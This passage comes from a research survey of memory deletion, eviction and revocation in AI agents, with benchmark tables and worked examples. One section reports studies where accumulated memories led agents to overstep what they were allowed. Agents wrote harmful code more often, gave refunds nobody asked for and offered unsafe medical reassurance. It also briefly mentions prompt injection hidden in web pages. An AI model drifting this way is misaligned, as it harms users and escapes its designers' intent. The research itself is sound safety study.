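| Strict | None | 38.9% (1,012) | 50.9% (1,178) | 63.3% (860) |
| Strict | Periodic | 39.0% (302) | 50.9% (467) | 61.8% (148) |
| Strict | History-based | 42.7% (784) | 51.8% (846) | 67.7% (755) |
| Strict | Combined | 42.9% (248) | 49.8% (323) | 63.5% (82) |
| Coarse | None | 31.4% (1,881) | 37.0% (1,161) | 60.7% (1,083) |
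| Coarse | Periodic | 30.3% (379) | 36.4% (426) | 59.6% (163) |
| Coarse | History-based | 32.0% (1,818) | 34.0% (1,019) | 53.1% (1,115) |
| Coarse | Combined | 29.5% (377) | 35.6% (372) | 53.8% (160) |

With a strict evaluator, combined deletion raised EHRAgent's score by four points while keeping a quarter of its records. Strict selection had a larger effect, scoring 26 points above adding everything, so most of the benefit came from storing fewer records to begin with. Under the same deletion rule, AgentDriver lost about a point, and CIC-IoT's score barely changed even with 82 records instead of 860.

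Deletion could do serious damage when the evaluator was coarse. History-based deletion cut the CIC-IoT score from 60.7% to 53.1%. The evaluator was a language model that often couldn't tell whether a diagnosis of network traffic was correct, so its errors sometimes led to good examples being deleted. The memory also ended 32 records larger than without deletion, so the evaluator must have let in more of the agent's answers even though fewer of them were right. Periodic deletion, which ignores the evaluator once a record is in memory, removed 85% of the records and lowered the score by only about one point. An operator with a poor evaluator would do better to delete records based on disuse, or not to delete at all.

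Xiong and colleagues attribute the gains from history-based deletion to the removal of records that look correct but make poor examples, a problem they call "misaligned experience replay". The deleted records had matched new tasks about as well as the surviving ones, but the agent's new outputs resembled the deleted records much less. This is consistent with their explanation but doesn't prove it, because a record that the agent tends to ignore may belong to a harder kind of task.

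A record's average can also become outdated. When the team reordered the tasks so that the main type changed partway through, history-based deletion did worse on EHRAgent than the combined rule, which also drops records that are no longer used.

### Memory that weakens refusals

Records of successful, harmless work can also change what an agent is willing to do. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, call this "misevolution", meaning that an agent's attempts to improve itself change its behavior in ways its designers didn't intend. Two of the study's experiments concern memory, and it also covers changes to the model, tools and workflow.

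In the first, a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B worked through SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of software bugs, for three rounds and distilled its experience into strategies. The researchers then asked it to write harmful programs, with and without those strategies in its context. Adding the strategies lowered its refusal rate from 99.4% to 54.4% and raised the share of requests for which it produced harmful code from 0.6% to 20.6%. With the strategies, the remaining 25% of requests were neither refused nor completed successfully. Nothing in the bug-fixing called for harmful code. The most likely explanation is that advice on how to complete coding tasks made the model more likely to complete the harmful ones too. A comparison with an irrelevant text of the same length would have helped to rule out the effect of a longer prompt.

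The second experiment used 40 invented cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each case gave the agent a history of past actions and the feedback on them, followed by a new request. In the service cases, refunds had earned high ratings, and agents began to offer refunds that nobody had asked for. In a medical case, earlier patients had liked being reassured, so the agent told a user who had been shot to take deep breaths. Seven leading models of 2025 gave unsafe responses in an average of 71.8% of cases with memory and in none without it.

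Shao and colleagues also ran a service agent for 100 rounds and tested it every ten. Its behavior was stable until round 60, when it abruptly became unsafe. According to the logs, it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating between rounds 50 and 60. The test used only one scenario and ten questions, so the exact round means little, but the pattern suggests that one influential record caused the change, rather than the number of records.

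In February 2026, several of the same researchers repeated the 40 cases on 11 newer models. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports the rate of unsafe responses for each model in each field. These rates average 12.5% without memory and 66% with it. In customer service, ten of the models went from 0% or 10% unsafe without memory to 90% or 100% with it. The exception was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which gave no unsafe response in any field, with or without memory. So models don't inevitably follow a bad precedent, although the report doesn't explain what made this one different.

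The sales results are harder to interpret. Ten models gave unsafe responses in 40% to 80% of the sales cases even without memory, whereas the 2025 study found none in that condition. Either the newer models behave differently or something in the test changed. Each field has only ten cases, so one case changes a score by ten percentage points.

Both teams tried adding a line to the prompt that told the agent to treat its memories as reference material and decide for itself. In the 2025 study, this raised the coding agent's refusals from 54.4% to 66.9% and lowered unsafe responses in the 40 cases from 71.8% to 51.4%. On the newer models, the average unsafe rate fell from 66% to 53%. GPT-5.2 became safe in every sales case but remained unsafe in every service case, and two models got worse in sales. Neither team tested deleting the misleading records and running the agent again. *Safety in Self-Evolving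 Agents*, a survey of 683 papers, reports that there is still little evidence on how to repair what developed from a bad record, or on what happens when the agent resumes learning.

Experience can also make an agent safer. Liu and colleagues let agents spend 48 hours on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where they could rewrite the file containing their core instructions. The researchers then gave one agent's rewritten file to four models and tried 30 attacks that hid malicious instructions in web pages. The number of successful attacks fell from 16 to 10 on the weakest model, from 7 to 4 on DeepSeek-V3.2, and by one on each of the other two. This is probably because about a third of the most popular posts on Moltbook were about safety.

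### Tracing failures to records

An agent that fails a task with memory might also have failed it without memory, so the failure alone doesn't show that a record caused it. For more direct evidence, *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, November 2026) collected 355 cases in which an agent with memory failed a task that it had solved in all three attempts without memory. The cases came from five memory systems, on tasks that ranged from household chores in a text-based game to customer service for a shop. For each case, a language model compared the failed run with a successful one, found where they diverged, and judged whether the agent had been following a record at that point.

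In 184 cases, or 52%, it had. These fell into four groups:

| What went wrong | Cases |
|---|---|
| The record was wrong | 70 |
| The record was sound but didn't apply to this task | 41 |
| The record applied but the agent misused it | 45 |
| The agent followed a sound record and passed over a better one | 28 |
| No link to any record | 171 |

In one case, the agent had to look at a vase under a desk lamp, and its memory contained an incorrect rule that the task is complete once the lamp is on and the object is beside it. The agent has to be holding the object, as the run behind the rule showed. It switched on the lamp, declared the task finished and failed. In another case, the record was sound but didn't apply. The agent had to carry out a request that Ronald had texted. It followed a lesson about replying to people who ask for information, and sent him a confirmation that the task hadn't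 called for.

Deletion suits only the first group. In the other 114 cases the record was sound, and removing it would have hurt the agent's performance on tasks where it applied. Better labels for when a record applies would help more in these cases.

The 52% is a share of the failures the team analyzed, and it doesn't measure how much memory raises an agent's failure rate. An agent's results vary from run to run. When Lee and colleagues reran the agent without memory, it failed 9.7% of the tasks it had mostly solved before, and some memory systems did no worse. The classification also depends on the agent's written reasoning, which the team acknowledges may differ from the actual cause of the failure.

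WikiTrace, the paper's own system, never deletes or edits a lesson. It links each lesson to a summary and a full record of the run it came from, which the agent can open when the lesson is unclear, contradicts another or comes from a failure. WikiTrace averaged 90.2 across eight sets of tasks, against 79.5 for the agent without memory and 87.0 for the same lessons without the links. It failed 4.5% of the tasks that the agent had mostly solved before, compared with 6.5% without the links. ExpeL, an older method that edits and removes rules as it learns, averaged 80.3.

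An agent that kept everything did best, at least on a small scale. Lee and colleagues built each memory from about 50 past tasks, with at most three lessons per task, and then froze it. The whole list fitted into the prompt. An agent that has run for months would have to search its memory for relevant lessons, and they leave that problem open. They also didn't test a version of WikiTrace that deletes lessons it has found to be wrong.

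WikiTrace also learned more from failed runs than from successful ones on the two benchmarks where the team compared them, and most from both together. It stores a lesson about what went wrong and labels the source as a failure. EHRAgent instead gives its model stored runs as examples to follow, without marking which ones failed, which may explain why strict selection worked so well there. Deleting failed runs makes sense when an agent can't label them, but may discard useful information when it can.

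### Size and quality

These experiments show that bad records do harm and careful selection helps. They are much weaker evidence that size itself is harmful, because the largest memories also held the most mistakes. When Xiong and colleagues separated size from quality, quality mattered more. When AgentDriver retrieved correct paths instead of its own, the memories built by the add-everything and coarse rules performed about equally well despite their different sizes. EHRAgent did much better when it could replace poor records within a 100-record limit than when it used a fixed memory of the same size.

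Periodic deletion comes closest to testing the effect of memory size alone. With strict selection, it removed between 60% and 83% of the records, and scores moved by no more than 1.5 points. This is weak evidence against the interference that Barman and colleagues describe, in which new records crowd out old ones, because the rule deletes records that searches rarely return, and those were hardly crowding out others. The memories were also small, with at most a few thousand records. Deleting records at random until a memory reached the same size would be a better test, since it would remove good and bad records alike. None of the three deletion rules does this, and studies that compare eviction rules usually test which records to drop rather than whether to drop any.

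Revoking examples would have given these agents the same gains as deleting them. With an archive, the operator could also have restored the good examples on CIC-IoT after discovering that the evaluator was removing them.

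## Tests of caps, decay and eviction rules

Xiong and colleagues' best deletion rules needed an evaluator that could tell good work from bad. Most agents have no such evaluator when their memory fills up, so their software deletes records based on things it can count, such as age and number of uses. According to *AMV-L* (2026), most agent frameworks give each record an expiry time and delete it when that time passes, whether or not it is still needed.

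### Choosing what to drop

Suppose Dana tells her agent on day 0 that penicillin gives her a rash. The agent uses that record once, on day 10, to fill in a form for her dentist. On day 30 she tells it her coffee order, which it uses 100 times, most recently on day 179. On day 180 the memory is full, and the agent must delete one of these two records to store a new one.

| Rule | What it compares | Allergy | Coffee order | Drops |
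|---|---|---|---|---|
| First in, first out (FIFO) | Age | 180 days | 150 days | Allergy |
| Least recently used (LRU) | Time since last use | 170 days | 1 day | Allergy |
| Least frequently used | Number of uses | 1 | 100 | Allergy |
| Decay | Retention | Practically 0 | 0.99 | Allergy |
| Combined score | Age, use and relevance | 0.09 | 0.44 | Allergy |
| Past usefulness | Answers improved | 1 | 95 | Allergy |
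| Expected harm | Chance of need × harm if missing | 10 | 0.95 | Coffee order |

FIFO drops the allergy only because Dana mentioned it before the coffee, but the next five rules would drop it in either order.

The decay row uses the Ebbinghaus curve with a decay rate that differs between records, as Zhong, Guo and colleagues (2023) proposed in *MemoryBank*:

$$R = e^{-t/S}$$

Here $t$ is in days, and $S$ is the record's strength, which starts at 1 and rises by 1 with each recall. The allergy record has a strength of 2 and was last used 170 days ago, so its retention is $e^{-85}$. Zhong and colleagues wanted an AI companion to seem more natural, and they call their model exploratory and highly simplified. If all records have the same strength, ranking them by $R$ is the same as ranking them by time since last use, which is LRU. *Causal Memory Policy* (2026) likewise describes MemoryBank's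 retention as tracking how recently the agent accessed a record.

The combined score comes from *Novel Memory Forgetting Techniques for Autonomous AI Agents* (Fofadiya and Tiwari, 2026). It is a weighted sum of recency, frequency of use and similarity to the current query. The table assumes equal weights, a decay rate of 0.01 per day, and a conversation about trains, to which neither record is relevant. Even if Dana were discussing antibiotics and the allergy's similarity rose from 0.1 to 0.9, its score would reach only 0.36, still below the coffee order's.

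A memory's measured usefulness depends on how the software calculates it. If the agent used the allergy record once and it helped, the record's average is 100%, compared with 95% for the coffee order, but an average based on a single use is poor evidence.

The last row assumes that Dana has a 1% chance of needing the allergy record in the next month and a 95% chance of needing the coffee order, and that lacking the allergy record when it's needed would be 1,000 times as bad as lacking the coffee order. The allergy record stays as long as that ratio is above 95. The other rows don't measure harm, so somebody has to supply that information, perhaps by exempting medical records from eviction.

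Records also differ in length, which turns eviction into a budget problem. Lia and Mazumder (2026), in *Learning What Not to Forget*, write it as

$$\max_{S}\sum_{i\in S}p_i \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{i\in S}c_i\le B,$$

where $S$ is now the set of records to keep, $p_i$ is a record's estimated relevance, $c_i$ is its length in tokens and $B$ is the budget. Computer scientists call this the knapsack problem. Lia and Mazumder use the standard shortcut of adding records in order of $p_i/c_i$ until no more fit. If every record has the same cost, as in Fofadiya and Tiwari's version, the problem reduces to sorting by score and keeping the top of the list.

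Lia and Mazumder trained a very small model to estimate $p_i$ from logs of earlier tasks. They tested it on 168 tasks in AppWorld, a simulated set of apps, using GPT-4.1-mini with a budget of 2,048 tokens for everything older than the last five steps. The agent completed 41.1% of the tasks with the learned rule, 34.5% with FIFO and 44.0% with its full history. On the 57 easiest tasks, it completed 42 with the learned rule and 33 with the full history. On the 63 hardest, it completed only 9 with the learned rule, compared with 11 with FIFO and 20 with the full history. This may be partly because the formula values each record separately and adds up the values. If a task needs both an access token and a file path, a memory that holds only the token gets half the credit, although the task still fails.

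### Past use and future need

The learned rule also depends on what counts as relevant in training. For AppWorld, a step counts if it introduces an identifier, such as a token or a path, that at least three later steps reuse. A similar definition for Dana's records would mark the allergy as irrelevant, because the agent has used it only once. For conversations, Lia and Mazumder tested how well each rule ranked the turns that later questions needed. Random ranking would score 0.5, and recency and decay scored 0.527 on one benchmark and 0.478 on another.

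For *Will My Assistant Remember My Allergy?*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 conversations of 30 rounds in which a user makes everyday requests and mentions two important facts in passing, such as a drug allergy or an emergency contact. The assistant's memory was the model's own cache of intermediate results, not an external store. With the full cache, the assistant recalled 97% of the facts. When the team compressed the cache to 20% of its size before asking about the facts, the assistant recalled 0% or 1% with every eviction rule tested.

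Earlier tests gave much better results because they compressed the cache with the question already in it. Recall was then 83% and 87% for two of the same rules. In actual use, a user might ask what to take for a sinus infection days after the software has decided what to keep. Zhu and colleagues also had a language model guess the question in advance, but this recovered only 9% of the facts in a simpler version of the test.

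The best rule ranked the facts above average, between 16th and 59th of about 161 blocks. A 20% budget keeps 32 blocks, but the rules reserve about 25 for the start of the conversation and its latest turns, which left only about seven for the rest of the conversation. Recall rose to 43% with a 40% budget and to 96.5% with an 80% budget. In 99% of failures, the assistant asked the user for the missing fact instead of inventing one, so the user could tell it was missing. Having the model write important facts to a separate list recovered 51%. The model missed the rest because it hadn't recognised them as worth storing, so this method also depends on predicting which facts will be needed, but at an earlier stage.

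Past use is a better guide to what to keep when the same needs recur. *Which Eviction Policy Should an LLM Cache Use?* (2026) compared seven rules for caches that store answers to common questions. When the cache had room for 10% of the entries, dropping the least frequently used answer beat FIFO by 6 to 9 percentage points, but the gap was only about one point with room for 30%. Dana's coffee order is like these questions because it comes up often, unlike her allergy.

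If past use doesn't help predict future questions, the choice of rule changes which facts the agent loses but has little effect on how many. Huang (2026) demonstrated this in *What Should an Agent Remember?* with streams of ten facts, a memory that held five, and questions drawn at random from the relevant facts. The recency rule kept the latest five facts. The random rule admitted each fact with probability one half and dropped the oldest when memory was full. The frequency rule dropped the fact whose words had been rarest so far.

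| Rule | All questions | 0–2 facts since | 3–5 facts since | 6–9 facts since |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recency | 46.8% | 100% | 58.5% | 0% |
| Random | 46.8% | 52.1% | 57.2% | 36.4% |
| Frequency | 45.8% | 93.1% | 45.3% | 11.1% |

The result had to be zero, because a memory that holds only the latest five facts can't contain one that six others have followed. A stronger search model didn't change these figures. It did help on real text from Wikipedia, though it could only find what the memory had kept.

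Huang also shows that comparisons of memory systems can easily mislead. An unlimited memory with good search scored 68.7 points higher than a five-fact memory with poor search. Giving the small memory the good search closed 15.5 points of that gap, and the other 53.2 came from access to facts that had been deleted from the small memory. A benchmark that reports one score per system can't separate the effect of better search from the effect of keeping more facts.

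### FadeMem

Wei, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *FadeMem*, developed MemoryBank's idea into a much more elaborate system. Each record has a strength $v$ between 0 and 1 and an importance

$$I = w_1\cdot\text{relevance} + w_2\frac{f}{1+f} + w_3\cdot\text{recency}.$$

Relevance is similarity to the recent conversation, and $f$ counts past accesses, giving more weight to recent ones. The fraction levels off as $f$ grows, reaching 0.9 at $f = 9$ and 0.99 at $f = 99$. Records with an importance of at least 0.7 go into a long-term layer with room for 1,000, and those below 0.3 go into a short-term layer with room for 500. Records in between stay in their current layer, which stops them from moving back and forth.

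Strength then falls with the record's age $a$ in days:

$$v(a) = v(0)\,e^{-\lambda a^{k}}, \qquad \lambda = 0.1\,e^{-\mu I}.$$

The exponent $k$ is 0.8 in the long-term layer and 1.2 in the short-term layer, and $\mu$ controls how much importance slows the decay. A record with zero importance loses half its strength in about 11 days in the long-term layer and 5 in the short-term one. With $\mu$ set at 1 for illustration, a long-term record with an importance of 0.7 takes 27 days to lose half its strength. Each access moves the strength part of the way back towards 1, but by less if the record has been accessed often lately.

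When a new record arrives, a language model compares it with similar ones. If two are compatible, the system keeps both but lowers the importance of the older one. If one covers the other, the model merges them. If they contradict each other, the system weakens the older record by an amount that grows with the time between them. This suits Dana's change of job, where six months separate the two records, but it works badly for a slip of the tongue. If she corrects herself a minute later, the wrong record keeps almost all its strength.

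The system also looks for groups of records that were created at about the same time and have a similarity above 0.75. A language model merges each group, and the system rejects the merger if a check finds that it lost too much information. The merged record starts at least as strong as the strongest original and decays more slowly. The system deletes any record whose strength falls below a threshold or that goes unused for too long.

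Over 30 simulated days, FadeMem retained 82.1% of critical facts, which include users' preferences and constraints, using 55% of the storage. Mem0, the best of the systems compared with it, retained 78.4% using all of its storage. Since Mem0 missed facts without saving any space, the measure must reflect more than deletion, perhaps including facts that a system never extracted or couldn't find. FadeMem's lead of 3.7 points could come from differences in deletion, extraction or retrieval.

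Wei and colleagues also removed parts of FadeMem and tested it on questions that require combining several facts from long conversations. The full system scored 29.4 on F1, a measure of overlap with the correct answer, compared with 28.4 for Mem0. FadeMem's score fell to 13.6 without merging, 19.5 without the two layers, and 22.9 without conflict handling. The team never removed decay alone, so the results are better evidence for merging than for forgetting.

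*Caching for the Future* (2026) removed decay from a memory system, and the system's three accuracy scores changed by at most 1.3 points. Its score for generalisation fell from 10.8 to 1.9, so decay may help in ways that average accuracy doesn't measure.

In *Selective Forgetting*, Rusu, Khanzadeh and Alalfi (2026) built a memory graph of 27,021 people, events, preferences and other items, scored each on recency, use, links and age, and deleted the lowest-scoring 9.8%. They tested the memory on 500 questions before and after pruning. F1 went from 0.292 to 0.293, and the share of answers judged correct went from 30.0% to 28.4%, with a confidence interval for that change from a loss of 3.8 points to a gain of 0.6. Light pruning therefore did little harm, but it saved little space and didn't improve the answers.

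### Decay that only lowers access

In *Oblivion*, Rana, Hung and colleagues (2026) use decay without deleting anything from the main store. Their system groups records into clusters by topic and gives each cluster a retention score

$$R = e^{-n/S}, \qquad S = (U+F+\epsilon)\,T,$$

where $n$ is the number of turns since the agent last used the cluster, $U$ and $F$ measure its usefulness and frequency of use on a scale from 0 to 1, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant. The "temperature" $T$ sets the overall speed of decay. At the team's preferred $T$ of 10, even a cluster with the highest possible usefulness and frequency falls below 1% after 100 turns without use.

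A low score makes a cluster's records less prominent in search results and more likely to leave the small working memory. But when the working memory seems inadequate for a question, the system searches the whole store by similarity, so a question about antibiotics could still retrieve the record of Dana's allergy. If the agent uses that record, its cluster's score rises again.

With GPT-4.1-mini, Oblivion answered 90.6% of questions about long chat histories correctly, compared with 89.0% for an ordinary search of the same histories. In a test with interleaved tasks, it solved 8.4 of 10 scenarios, against 6.3 for an agent that read as much of the history as fitted into its context. When tasks stretched over 120,000 tokens, it solved 6.7 of 11, against 6.4, and cost $9.40 to run instead of $35.20, though it took 34% longer. Oblivion also decides when to search, splits questions into parts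 and stores facts separately from episodes. Rana and colleagues don't report its accuracy without decay, so the results don't show how much decay contributed. They find that $T$ needs tuning for each task. At 1 or 3, retention dropped to almost nothing, while at 50 hardly anything faded and the system kept retrieving.

Fofadiya and Tiwari also report that their combined score improves accuracy within a fixed budget, but their evidence is very thin. They give their own results mainly as lower bounds, such as accuracy above 93.3% and F1 above 0.643, and those bounds are the best figures from two earlier papers by other teams. Their main example of memory getting worse over time, a fall from 0.455 to 0.05, comes from a model that had learned conversations through training, so it isn't evidence of what happens when an external store holds too many records.

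### TraceRetain and the limits of short benchmarks

In *Selective Memory Retention for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Reddy (2026) investigated when the choice of rule matters. The study used ALFWorld, a text-based game of household chores such as putting a clean apple in the fridge. A GPT-5-mini agent stored a summary of each attempt and retrieved up to five for the next task. Reddy's own rule, TraceRetain, scores records on features such as success, age, use and redundancy, with weights either fixed or tuned on 20 tasks.

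In the clean condition, memory contained only the agent's own attempts. In the noisy condition, Reddy added three failed attempts at the same task after every real one, so that 75% of the records were distractors. Precision is the share of retrieved records that were both successful and closely related to the task. These are the results for one sequence of 100 tasks, with every limited memory capped at 50 records:

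| Memory | Tasks solved, clean | Tasks solved, noisy | Precision, clean | Precision, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88 | 88 | – | – |
| Unlimited | 99 | 95 | 20.2% | 12.4% |
| FIFO | 97 | 94 | 15.8% | 3.8% |
| TraceRetain, fixed weights | 99 | 96 | 16.1% | 15.4% |
| TraceRetain, tuned weights | 97 | 97 | 16.9% | 16.6% |

Memory clearly helped on clean tasks, but the choice of rule made no detectable difference. Agents using LRU, decay or random eviction each solved 96 tasks, and the agent that dropped the least frequently used record solved 94. The confidence intervals all overlapped. A second sequence of 100 tasks and a longer run of 200 gave similar results.

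Noise sharply reduced precision for the unlimited and FIFO memories. FIFO did worst because its 50 places held only the latest 12 or 13 real attempts. Task success barely changed. The unlimited memory solved four fewer tasks than before and FIFO three fewer, and the intervals overlapped again. Reddy notes that both versions of TraceRetain were significantly better than no memory under noise, while FIFO and the unlimited memory were not. This doesn't show that TraceRetain was better than either of them, since 97 and 94 are too close to tell apart.

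A larger effect would have been hard to see in this game because the agent solved 88 tasks without any memory, leaving only 12 to gain. If each rule were tested on a separate sample, an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 94% and 97% would require about 750 tasks per rule. The noise also favoured TraceRetain, because the method penalises failed attempts and every distractor was a failed attempt labelled as such. By contrast, a stale record like Dana's train rule has a long history of success. Reddy acknowledges that the test favours the method and that the noisy condition used a single sequence.

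Higher precision also did not mean more solved tasks. On 50 new tasks, the unlimited memory had the highest precision, at 45.2%, but solved 47, one or two fewer than the capped memories. *Forgetful but Faithful* (Alqithami, 2025) compared six forgetting rules in 300 simulated runs and reports that a hybrid rule had the best composite score, about 0.91. Because that score includes privacy and cost, deleting more can offset lost recall.

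Given the near-null result, a simple rule will probably be enough for an operator with a strong model and a few hundred fairly clean records. The result doesn't show what happens after months of use. The largest memory in the study held 400 records, while Barman and colleagues used up to 10,000 competing records to measure interference. Household chores in a game also recur in a few standard forms, so losing one example seldom matters when a similar one remains. Few benchmarks include facts that come up only rarely, such as an allergy mentioned once in March and again in November.

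### Setting tool results aside

An agent can avoid some of these guesses about what it will need later by keeping the original somewhere else. Franke (2026), in *Agent-Controlled Forgetting for Tool-Using Agents*, applied this to the context window, where tool output quickly piles up. After reading a result, the agent may replace it with a short note, and the software stores the exact original in an archive, from which the agent can retrieve it later. The agent can't remove the user's messages or its own in this way, so the instructions stay word for word.

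In the main test, an agent had to fix a faulty checkout page in a demo web shop and then complete an unrelated programming task. Franke ran the test once with this method and once with the agent retaining everything.

| | Everything retained | Results set aside |
|---|---|---|
| Final prompt | 912,492 tokens | 231,951 tokens |
| Total input | 45.8 million tokens | 23.0 million tokens |
| Estimated cost | $4.38 | $1.28–1.44 |
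| Calls to the model | 121 | 185 |
| Time | 1,730 seconds | 2,025 seconds |

The agent replaced 26 results, totaling about 2.2 million characters, with fewer than 10,000 characters of notes. The final prompt was 75% smaller and total input fell by half, but the run took 17% longer. Both versions passed the two checks on the repair, but each failed part of the second task.

Some of the saving may be luck, because there was only one run of each kind. Late in the first task, the agent that kept everything received a browser result of almost 2.5 million characters, which stayed in its prompt for the rest of the session. In another pair of runs, on building an application, the method saved nothing and the final prompt was 6% larger. In an earlier browser task, the method used 63% fewer tokens but scored 4 out of 12, compared with 6 for the full history. A later repeat of the method also scored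 6.

Archiving a result doesn't erase it, as Franke notes, and the archived copies matched the originals exactly. But the agent never retrieved one in the main test, so the test doesn't show whether an agent would notice that its note was missing something and go back to the archive for it.

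## Experiments with changed facts and mistaken lessons

After Dana changes jobs, her agent holds two records of her employer, and a search for where she works may return both. The old record would be harmless if the model always used the newer one. Experiments on the context window show that models often don't, although the stronger ones now do in simple cases.

### Old values beside new ones

Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, gave models a stream of updates to 46 categories, such as "visual art: Pollock" and later "visual art: seascape", and then asked for the latest value of each. Each category received between 3 and 400 values. Accuracy fell by roughly the same number of points each time that number doubled. Many of the wrong answers were earlier values of the same category. Psychologists call this proactive interference, meaning that old learning gets in the way of new.

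Telling the models to forget barely helped. Wang and Sun inserted instructions such as "Forget all the previous updates to visual art" late in the stream. At 100 updates, accuracy rose by less than 10 percentage points, and the wrong answers began to cluster among values given just before the instruction. Faking the end of a task worked better. The team inserted a question about the current values, an invented reply, and a request to track the updates that followed. Gemini 2.0 Flash then did as well at 150 updates as it normally did at 30 to 45. But this method makes a model discount everything before the inserted text, which would include old facts that are still true.

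Chattaraj and Raj (2026), in *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, ran a similar test on 39 models and also asked for the first value in each category. As the number of values per category rose from 3 to 300, average accuracy fell from 94% to 3% on the latest value and from 94% to 25% on the first. Of the errors on latest values, 56.1% were earlier values from the same category, and in most of the rest the model gave no value. Averaged over the 3-to-300 range on a logarithmic scale, Claude 4.5 Opus recalled about 91% of the latest values, while o1, an early reasoning model, recalled about 12%.

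Long inputs are hard for models, so these results need a control for length. Wang and Sun kept the text the same and varied how many categories they asked about. Llama 4 Maverick was almost perfect when asked about two categories and scored below 5% when asked about 46. Length alone can't explain the drop, but each category had just as many old values in both cases, so the drop may mainly show that answering 46 questions at once is hard.

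In a cleaner test, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Changes*, asked models for the current value of a single variable and used unrelated lines to keep the prompt length constant. Qwen2.5-7B was nearly perfect when the variable had never changed and got worse as old values accumulated. Of its 333 wrong answers, 331 were old values of that variable. With 256 old values, GPT-4o gave an old one on 32 of 36 prompts, whereas GPT-5 and a Gemini model answered all 36 correctly. A strong model will therefore probably find Dana's current employer among a few old ones.

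Models still made errors on harder histories. Guo and colleagues wrote logs of 2,048 operations that moved items among 16 slots, then asked models what a given slot contained. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 9 of 40 questions correctly and Claude Opus 4.8 answered 18, though nine of Opus's responses hit the output limit. Both answered all 40 correctly when given a snapshot of the final state. The difficulty here is more in working through a long chain of moves than in choosing between an old value and a new one. This is a good reason to maintain a snapshot, which an ordinary program could do for a warehouse, but doing so doesn't require deleting the log.

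Telling a model that a fact was outdated did not always stop it from giving that fact as the answer. In one dialogue, a user switched from visual learning to reading and later remarked that visual "was an earlier choice" and "is no longer current". Asked for the latest preference, Qwen2.5-7B still answered "visual". Moving such remarks closer to the question, with the same wording, raised its rate of outdated answers from 14.8% to 36.7%. GPT-4o gave no outdated answers with the remarks in either position.

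The models hadn't lost the new value. Guo and colleagues trained a simple classifier to read the current value from a model's internal state just before it answered. When Qwen gave an old value, the classifier still assigned the current one an average probability of 84.8%, compared with 3% to 6% for classifiers trained on shuffled labels. The team traces the error to attention, the mechanism that decides how much each part of the input contributes to the next word. Attention shares add up to 1, so old values compete with the current one. If the current value gets $w$ times the weight of each of $k$ old values, its share among them is

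$$\frac{w}{w+k}.$$

If the current value gets $w = 20$ times the weight of each old value, its share of the total weight is 95% against one old value, 50% against 20 and 17% against 100. *Learning to Forget* (2026) similarly points out that standard attention includes every cached entry in every computation and has no way to inhibit selected ones.

Guo and colleagues then manually shifted attention away from the old values and towards the current one. On five small models, this raised accuracy from 5–47% to 81–95% without changing the weights. But the method needs a parser to identify the current value first. Software with that information could instead leave the old values out of the prompt or add a line stating the current one. The added line worked better than shifting attention in four of the seven models tested and worse in the other three.

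Sometimes a model sees only the outdated record, without the current one. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) collected 317 cases in which official medical, legal, software or platform guidance had changed. They took questions that models answered correctly from their weights and added one genuine but outdated document to each. The models weren't told to trust the document, but it overturned 30% of correct answers from a Llama model and 37% from a Qwen model. In a separate stress test, GPT-5.5 abandoned 74 of 83 correct medical answers.

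For 50 of the changes, Ahmed and colleagues showed the models the same document with two different current dates, one before the guidance lapsed and one after, and the models barely adjusted their answers. When the prompt also stated when the guidance had stopped applying, Qwen2.5-72B switched answers correctly in all 50 cases and Llama-3.1-70B in 47 or 50, depending on the format. So "Dana worked at Harrow Pike until September" is a much safer record than "Dana works at Harrow Pike" with a March date attached.

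### When memory is worse than no memory

Instead of relying on the model to ignore a stale record, the software can keep it out of the context. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *TEPA*, built a memory that does this by revocation. Each record has a key, which says what it is about, and a value. For Dana, the key might be "employer" and the value "Harrow Pike". The record also counts the observations that support it, $s$, and those that conflict with it, $f$. An observation conflicts when it has the same key and a different value. The system estimates the chance that a record is still valid as

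$$q = \frac{s+1}{s+f+2}.$$

The system revokes a record if $q$ drops below 0.3 after at least five observations, or if the record's recent success rate drops below 0.34 with at least three outcomes available. The system proposes a replacement value only after three observations support it.

The second test matters most for old habits. Suppose the train rule has led to 100 successful bookings when Dana moves. Under the first test alone, $q$ would fall below 0.3 only after 235 conflicting observations, or most of a year of weekday trips to the wrong city. Under the second test, two failures are enough if the recent rate covers the last three outcomes.

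Zhou and colleagues tested this on streams of 160 tasks in which the correct tool changed without warning. Each stream had a stable phase, a phase of light change, a full reversal, and a return to the original state. A second version ran real programs on real files. These are the success rates during the full reversal:

| Memory | Simulated tools | Real files |
|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 0.210 | 0.203 |
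| Overwrite after a success | 0.210 | 0.203 |
| No memory | 0.309 | 0.298 |
| Clear memory after failures | 0.796 | 0.771 |
| TEPA | 0.950 | 0.950 |

An agent that kept everything did worse than one with no memory. TEPA scored 0.950, or two failures in a phase of 40 tasks. Its errors came mostly just after the reversal, before enough conflicts had accumulated. With revocation switched off, it scored 0.211.

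The overwriting rule had little chance to work in this test because it replaced a record only after the agent succeeded with a new value, which rarely happens when the agent keeps following the old record. Clearing the memory after failures, a much cruder method than TEPA, achieved most of the gain.

The paper also gives a condition for when memory does harm. Let $S_0$ be the success rate without memory, and $b$ the improvement from records that are still current. Let $\xi$ be the probability that a stale record reaches the model, and $\eta$ the probability that the model follows it when it does. The model follows a stale record on a share $\xi\eta$ of tasks. If it would otherwise have got those tasks right, its success rate with memory is

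$$S = S_0 + b - \xi\eta,$$

which is below $S_0$ whenever

$$\xi\eta > b.$$

Suppose Dana's agent handles 60% of her travel requests correctly without memory, and current records add 25 points. The old train rule reaches the model on half of the requests, and the model follows it 60% of the time when it does. Then $\xi\eta$ is 0.30, which exceeds the 0.25 gain from current records, so success falls to 55%. If revocation cuts the rule's exposure from 50% to 20%, $\xi\eta$ drops to 0.12 and success rises to 73%. A better model could achieve the same improvement by following the rule less often.

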